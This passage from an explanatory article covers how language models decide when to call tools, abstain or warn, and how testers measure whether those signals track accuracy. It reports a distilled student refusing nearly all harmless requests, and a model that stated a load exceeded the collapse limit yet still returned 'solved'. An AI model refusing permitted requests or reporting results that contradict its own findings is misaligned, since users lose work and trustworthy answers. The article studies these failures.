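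Probes for utility were less reliable. Need depends only on the model and the question, but utility also depends on what the tool will return and what the model will do with it. A calculator's output is easy to predict, so for arithmetic the hard part is predicting whether the model will enter the right calculation and use the result.

It is possible to build this into the basic recipe by running each training question both with and without the tool:

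| Without the tool | With the tool | What to train |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Answer directly, unless the tool is noticeably more reliable |
| Wrong | Right | Call the tool |
| Right | Wrong | Answer directly, and work on how the model uses the tool |
| Wrong | Wrong | Abstain, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person |

Each cell should be based on several pairs of runs, because a single pair would be noisy for the same reason as a single attempt in the first table. For Llama 3.2 3B, the large squares all belong in the last row. The original recipe would have taught the model to call a calculator that it couldn't use.

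### Copying another model's calls

Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on it. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) shows that this method can move the point at which a model hands off.

In one experiment, the prompt let a model either solve a maths problem itself or call a calculator. The teacher called the calculator in only 7.2% of its outputs. A student trained to match the teacher's outputs as a whole called it on nearly every problem and was more accurate.

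This happens because whole-output training favours a first step after which student and teacher agree about the rest. Strauss and colleagues prove that it behaves as if the teacher's probability for each next token were proportional to

(teacher's probability) × *e*^−*D*

where *D* measures how much the student and teacher disagree about everything that follows. After a calculator call there is probably little left to disagree about, whereas a worked solution offers many chances to diverge.

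If the choice between calling and solving is a single token, and *D* is 0 after a call and 5 after starting a solution, the weights are 0.072 for calling and 0.928 × *e*^−5 ≈ 0.006 for solving. After normalization, the student trains towards a teacher that calls about 92% of the time, although the real teacher calls only 7.2% of the time.

The distortion helped here because a student is usually weaker than its teacher and needs the calculator more often. Copying the teacher's rate of calculator use would have left the student attempting problems it couldn't solve alone. But a student that uses the calculator on nearly every problem has learned something close to a fixed rule of always using a tool, rather than where its limit lies.

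The same bias can do harm when refusing is the easy way to agree with the teacher. In another experiment, a student trained on whole outputs refused nearly all of a set of harmless requests, although its teacher refused only 17.5%. Training that compares one token at a time avoids the bias and brings the student's choices closer to its teacher's. But matching the teacher is still the wrong target for handing off unless the two models fail on the same questions, so the labels should come from the student's own attempts.

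### What can go wrong after the call

Correctly deciding to call a tool is only the first step. Suppose a user asks for the total weight in kilograms of 37 parcels that weigh 850 grams each. The answer is 31.45 kilograms.

| Failure | What happens | Answer given | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument | The model enters 37 × 580 | 21.46 kg | Comparing the inputs with the request |
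| Wrong unit | The model enters 37 × 850 and takes the result as kilograms | 31,450 kg | A tool that requires a unit with every input |
| Miscopied result | The tool returns 31.45 and the model writes 34.15 | 34.15 kg | Software that compares the answer with the tool's output |
| Unavailable tool | The call fails and the model guesses | 32.45 kg | A record showing that no calculation took place |

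Casting out nines would miss the wrong argument and the miscopied result, because swapping two digits doesn't change their sum.

Gemini's miscopied totals and Llama 3.1 8B's unit errors in code were earlier examples of such failures. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 of CARL's wrong answers on the hardest search benchmark and found that 48 followed an irrelevant search result. Another 14 came from a badly worded query, 16 from losing a fact while extracting it, 12 from faulty reasoning, and 7 from a wrong final answer despite correct notes. A calculator would remove most of the first group, since it doesn't return irrelevant results, but the other errors all have counterparts in arithmetic.

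Software can prevent miscopying by inserting the tool's result directly into the answer. It can't as easily detect a wrong argument or unit, because that requires understanding the request. The best protection may be for the model to show what it calculated. If it writes "37 × 850 g = 31,450 g, or 31.45 kg", the user can see the inputs and could notice if the model had entered 580 instead of 850. "31.45 kg, checked with a calculator" doesn't show the inputs, and could even do harm by leading the user to trust an input that the calculator couldn't check.

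Sometimes the user hasn't supplied an argument that the tool needs. If the user gives the number of parcels but not their weight, the model should ask for the weight. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether models choose correctly among calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and admitting that the available tools can't answer the request. The best tool-using models of the time had considerable room for improvement on this test. Training on comparisons between better and worse responses helped considerably more than ordinary fine-tuning.

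When a tool such as a calculator is unavailable, the model should apply the lower threshold for answering without one, which was 90% in the earlier calculation. If it answers, it should tell the user that the calculator failed and that it worked out the figure itself. Otherwise it should say that it couldn't complete the calculation, and perhaps offer a rough estimate labeled as one. If a program reads the output, the model should put the same information in a separate field, with one code for a result from the calculator, another for a result it worked out itself, and a third for no result.

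When a tool fails, a model can still answer most of the questions it could have answered alone. Kumar and colleagues forced the larger CARL model to call a tool on 200 such questions and then tampered with the output. Accuracy was 85.5% with a working search, 83.0% when the search returned nothing, 79.5% with an irrelevant passage and 78.0% with garbled text. Bad output lowered accuracy more than no output, so a tool that fails should return a clear error instead of unreliable text.

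If the tool fails on a question beyond the boundary, the model can't answer reliably from its own knowledge. CARL's reward doesn't encourage it to say so, because a wrong answer and an honest "the tool failed" both score 0. Even so, CARL gave confident wrong answers to only 9% of a sample of tool-dependent search questions, compared with 24% for Search-R1. Its accuracy figures imply that it failed on roughly 70% of such questions overall, so most of its failures must have taken some other form, which Kumar and colleagues don't describe. To directly train a model to report failure honestly, a developer could make some tool calls fail on purpose and, as TruthRL does for abstention, score an admission above a wrong answer.

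## How can a tester check that the signal changes where accuracy changes?

An abstention, a tool call or a drop in stated confidence is useful if it comes at the same part of the range as the drop in accuracy. To check this, a tester can measure accuracy and the signal separately and then compare them:

1. Write a program that generates questions with exact answers, and confirm the answers with a second program that uses a different method.
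2. Vary one property at a time, such as the number of digits, and keep everything else the same. Start with widely spaced values, then test every value around any change.
3. Make the model answer every question, without tools and without the option to abstain. This gives the accuracy profile.
4. Ask the same questions in new conversations, with the prompt and tools that users will have, and record the signal.
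5. Compare the two results at each part of the range.

A model that declines hard sums looks accurate on the ones it answers, so the tester has to measure accuracy across the task's range in a run where the model answers everything. The tester needs to measure the signal in separate conversations, because asking a model about its limits can change what it does, as happened with Qwen3-8B and the calculator. The tester should also decide what counts as a pass before the first run.

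The table shows such a test on another invented model, with 1,000 sums at each length. For simplicity, the model gives the same answer whenever it answers a particular sum. Risk is again the error rate among answered sums, and a missed warning is a wrong answer with no signal.

| Digits | Accuracy when made to answer | Coverage | Risk | False alarms | Missed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 100% | 0.2% | 0 | 2 |
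| 20 | 99.0% | 99% | 0.9% | 9 | 9 |
| 30 | 90.0% | 97% | 9.3% | 20 | 90 |
| 40 | 60.0% | 80% | 32.5% | 60 | 260 |
| 50 | 20.0% | 10% | 50.0% | 150 | 50 |
| 60 | 5.0% | 1% | 80.0% | 48 | 8 |

For a user who needs 90% accuracy, the model should start abstaining just past 30 digits. By linear interpolation between the measured points, it first abstains on half the sums at about 44 digits, roughly 14 digits too late. Most of the missed warnings are between those two lengths. At *t* = 0.9, the model's answers to 40-digit sums score −1,800, whereas abstaining on all of them would score 0.

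Comparing the midpoints of the two curves would be a mistake, because the signal would look well placed when it suits only a user who is content with 50% accuracy. Accuracy falls through 50% at about 42 digits, close to the 44 at which abstention rises through 50%.

Whether false alarms are a fault also depends on which side of the boundary they fall. At 50 digits the model withheld 150 correct answers, but it was reasonable to abstain there because it gets only 20% of such sums right. Many false alarms at 10 digits, where the model is reliable, would be a fault.

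The same comparison works for other signals. For stated confidence, the tester compares average confidence with accuracy at each length. For tool calls, the tester records how often the model calls the tool and how often the final answer is right, since a call with the wrong inputs doesn't help.

### How many questions each part of the range needs

If a model's error rate is *e* and its errors are independent, the chance that it answers *n* questions without a mistake is

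(1 − *e*)^*n*

A model with a 5% error rate would answer 59 questions without a mistake only about 4.8% of the time. So no errors in 59 questions supports an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence, a result also published in Quality Digest, a trade publication for manufacturers. No errors in 300 questions supports a rate below about 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a shortcut for the same calculation. After *n* operations without a complication, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

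The table gives the number of questions needed for 95% confidence.

| Error rate to rule out | With no errors | With at most one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A test that allows no errors often fails good models. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would pass the 299-question test only 74% of the time, but it would pass the 473-question test, which allows one error, 92% of the time. The tester has to choose between the two in advance, because adding questions after seeing an error until the result looks acceptable invalidates the 95% figure.

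The calculation assumes that the trials are nearly independent and that the questions represent those met in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out both conditions for tests of harmful outputs. A tester who tries three hundred rewordings of one sum learns about that sum, but very little about others of the same length. Kaur also shows that a run without failures provides very little evidence about rare failures. Suppose the failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. A run of 520 trials without a failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77.

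Common error bars are misleading in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the usual formula gives an error bar of zero when a model gets everything right. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 20 out of 20 on 100-digit sums, so the formula implies that its accuracy is exactly 100%. The Wilson interval for that score, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

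Testing many lengths also raises the chance of a false pass. If a model's error rate is 1% at each of 20 lengths, each length has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-question test by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 597 questions per length. A tester can keep it at 5% with only 299 questions per length by starting with the shortest sums and stopping at the first length that fails, but this would miss any recovery at longer lengths, like GPT-5's at multiples of three digits.

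### Why a pooled test can pass while one part fails

Suppose a model gets 99.9% of short sums right but only 10% of long ones, and long sums make up 0.5% of requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it makes about 10 errors on short sums and 45 on long ones, for an overall error rate of 0.55%. This average is correct and falls within a 1% limit, yet the model fails on nine out of ten long sums. A random test of 300 requests has a 22% chance of including no long sums.

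The tester should set the number of questions separately for each part of the range instead of copying the mix found in actual use. Bowyer and colleagues likewise advise analysing each sub-task of a benchmark separately, because a benchmark's overall size doesn't justify narrow error bars for a sub-task with few questions.

Random sampling is especially poor at finding isolated failures. A tester who asks a model to add 10 days to random dates between 2000 and 2199 would need about 21,900 questions to have a 95% chance of catching a false leap-year rule. Asking only about 25 February in each of those years takes 200 questions and is certain to include the failure.

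Pooling sums of different lengths can also make a signal look better than it is. The first invented model's AUROC was about 0.97 when it stated 99% confidence on short sums and 10% on long ones. Among the short sums alone it is 0.5, because all of them get the same figure. The signal separates short sums from long ones, but at a length where the model gets 60% of sums right, it doesn't help the user tell which answers are correct.

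### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A tester can use measured results to decide how confident a model must be before it answers. Conformal risk control does this with a guarantee that holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. The tester collects *n* questions with known answers, records the model's confidence and whether it was right, and then picks the lowest threshold at which

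(number of wrong answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the acceptable error rate. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. With 999 questions and α at 1%, the model may give at most nine wrong answers at the chosen threshold.

The guarantee is that, on average, no more than 1% of future requests will get a wrong answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average covers the random choice of both the tester's questions and the future requests. An unlucky set of test questions can therefore produce too low a threshold.

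The guarantee also counts errors as a share of all requests, including those the model declines. If the model answers only 200 of the 999 questions and gets nine wrong, it meets the 1% limit, but 4.5% of the answers people receive are wrong. Most users care more about the error rate among the answers they receive.

Controlling the error rate among answers is harder. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of wrong answers, but it can also remove right answers and leave the wrong ones, so the error rate among answers may go up. The original proof doesn't cover this. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, supplies a weaker guarantee for the simple rule of taking the lowest threshold at which the measured error rate is acceptable:

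P(correct | answered) ≥ 1 − α − 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[*K*] / (*n* + 1)

The tester ranks the questions by confidence, and *K* is the largest number of places the threshold moves in that ranking when the tester leaves out any one question. With α at 5%, 999 questions and an average *K* of 2, the guaranteed accuracy is 94.6% instead of 95%. The reduction is small if high-confidence answers are usually right, and can be larger otherwise.

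Other methods keep the error rate among answers below a limit with a stated probability, instead of on average. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one, COIN, that uses upper confidence bounds like those in the sample-size calculations. The number of questions a tester needs depends heavily on the choice of bound. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compares several bounds, including a general one that also works for answers with partial credit. With that bound, a tester needs about 15,000 answers without an error to be 90% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If each answer is either right or wrong, the tester can use the exact calculation, which requires 230 answers without an error.

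No threshold can rescue a model that makes too many errors without a lot of abstaining. Kotte gives the minimum share of questions it must decline as

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

where μ is the error rate when it answers everything. The first invented model has a μ of 18.8%, so it must decline at least 18% of requests to bring its error rate down to 1%. Declining all the long sums, which are 20% of requests, comes close to that minimum. For an error rate of 0.1% the minimum is only 18.7%, but the model can't get near it, because it gives the same confidence to every short sum and 1% of those are wrong. It would have to decline everything.

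All these guarantees require the tester's questions to resemble the ones the model gets in use. In 16 cases where the model's error rate was above the target, Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of those cases.

A change in the mix of questions alone can cause this. Suppose the first invented model abstains on a random half of the long sums. When long sums make up 20% of requests, it gives wrong answers to 9.8% of all requests, which is within a 10% limit. When they make up half, it gives wrong answers to 23%. Setting a separate threshold for each length avoids the problem, as long as the sums at each length stay similar.

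The risk a tester reports also depends on the labels used to judge correctness, according to *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a paper on models that write database queries. The parser that rejected correct answers in scientific notation would have led a tester to set the threshold far too high.

### A test at known distances from a limit

The best recent template for such a test is *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, in which Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether 12 models would decline to analyse engineering designs that cannot exist. They made 4,860 calls in October 2026, using two kinds of problem: a steel beam that may be loaded beyond the point of collapse, and a turbine disk that may be spun beyond the speed at which it bursts.

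Two programs with different algorithms calculated each limit. The generator then set the stated load or speed at a chosen distance from the limit:

margin = stated value / limit − 1

A margin of +10% means the load is 10% beyond the collapse point, and a margin of −10% means the beam can bear the load. Margins across the study ranged from 0.01% to 30% on either side of collapse. The same generator produced the valid and impossible designs, so a model couldn't tell them apart by their style.

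Yang and Wang checked this by testing how well the stated load or speed alone predicted which designs were impossible. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.57, close to guessing. It had been between 0.94 and 1.00 on the problems from their previous study, so a model could have scored well on those without doing any mechanics.

The models had to return several engineering quantities and a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". In separate conversations, they calculated only the limit. The table shows results for seven of the models, given a prompt that didn't mention impossible designs. The last column counts the limits accurate enough to detect the violation.

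| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | False alarms on valid designs (of 38) | Limits accurate enough (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

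Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted beams loaded 10 to 30% above the collapse load. Their typical error in calculating a limit was at most 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation, so imprecise arithmetic can't explain why they accepted these beams. For one beam loaded 30% above the collapse load, Claude Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit and still returned "solved". Gemini 4 Argon scored low for a different reason, because on 15 of the 17 beams it missed, the call ended without an answer.

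A test needs valid designs as well as impossible ones. GPT-6 Luna rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams, but it also flagged nearly half of the valid designs, which a test of impossible beams alone would have missed.

Yang and Wang then tried a simpler question on new designs, asking only whether the load or speed was possible. Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 that it received, and neither rejected a possible design. In one of the full-answer formats, Claude Opus 5 had accepted 21 of the same 40. The difference was clearest for the ten beams loaded 0.03% or 0.1% too heavily. Claude Opus 5 rejected none of them in that format and all of them when asked only about feasibility. The feasibility question is a separate task, so this doesn't prove that the model detected the problem while writing its full answers.

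Attempts to fix the full answers had mixed results. Stating the scoring rule for *t* = 0.9 in the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.8's rejections of impossible disks from 5 of 18 to all 18, with no false alarms, but the same prompt led Claude Haiku 5.5 to flag 16 of 20 valid beams. Giving Claude Opus 5 a Python tool made no detectable difference. It accepted 28 impossible designs with the tool, and for 22 of them its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

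The original beam problems left one assumption about a support unstated, and under a different reading, 14 of the 20 impossible beams were possible. When Yang and Wang stated the assumption, Claude Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20, so the ambiguity explains only part of the failure. Some of the smallest violations could also disappear if a model treated the given numbers as rounded.

These limits come from the problem rather than the model's competence, so even a perfect model should decline, as with other unanswerable questions. The rejection rates therefore don't predict how the same models would handle long sums.

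A tester could use the same design, placing questions at known distances from a measured boundary. If a model's accuracy falls below the required level at 30 digits, sums of 27 and 33 digits lie 10% to either side. Using one generator, measuring ability in separate conversations and counting false alarms all work the same way. Yang and Wang could calculate their limits exactly, but a competence boundary is an estimate with a margin of error, so a signal that seems to change one digit too late may be in the right place.

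A model might correctly say, when asked about its ability, that it can't reliably add sixty-digit numbers, yet add two of them without mentioning that limit when asked for the total. Only a test with the prompt used in practice would reveal the missing warning.

### Checks against false success

A signal can change where accuracy changes in one test but not in others, so a tester should vary the conditions that might have produced the match.

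*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open models on five wordings of each question. When the models classified reviews as positive or negative, Mistral-7B's accuracy varied by 50 percentage points across four of the wordings, while Phi-4-mini's varied by 8. The confidence signal also depended on the wording. Mistral-7B usually gave a readable confidence figure, but with one wording it did so on only 0.2% of the same test's questions. Its average rate across all the wordings still looked moderate, so a tester should report each wording separately and count a missing confidence figure as a missing signal.

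Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, use a stricter measure, reliable@*k*, which counts a task as passed only if the model succeeds on all *k* versions of it. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original instructions, but its score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%, when it had to pass ten versions of each. Changing a length limit from 600 words to 610 was enough to make a small model fail many tasks.

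Part of such a drop would happen without any change in wording. If a model had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each of ten attempts, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. To measure the effect of wording, a tester should compare ten versions of a question with ten repeats of the original.

**Length and other visible cues.** A signal may follow how hard a question looks, which was the main objection to probes. For addition, a tester can write two sets of sixty-digit sums, one with no columns that total 9 or 10 and one with thirty such columns. If a model gets each of these columns wrong 2% of the time and makes no other errors, its accuracy is 100% on the first set and about 55% on the second. A signal based on length would be the same for both. The tester should also include questions that look hard but are easy, such as adding 1 to a sixty-digit number that ends in 4, and count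 abstaining on them as a false alarm.

Yang and Wang wanted their models to work without tools, but they couldn't turn off the tools built into Google's command-line program, and some Gemini calls used them. A tester should check the record of each call before concluding that a model did a calculation unaided.

It makes sense to retest after every change, because a new model version, reasoning setting or tool can move the boundary, the signal or both. Results can also shift without any announced change. Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 impossible disks in one set of runs and 13 of the same 18 nine days later, with the same prompt. Chance could explain a difference of that size, but Yang and Wang couldn't rule out a change in how the company was running the model. They compared prompts using runs started at the same time, which keeps such shifts from being mistaken for the effect of a prompt.

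A retest that only needs to detect serious damage can be smaller than the original test. With 59 questions at each length, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error wherever the error rate has risen to 5%. The questions should be new, because a later model may have trained on the published ones. Yang and Wang have kept 76 problems hidden from every model to check for this.
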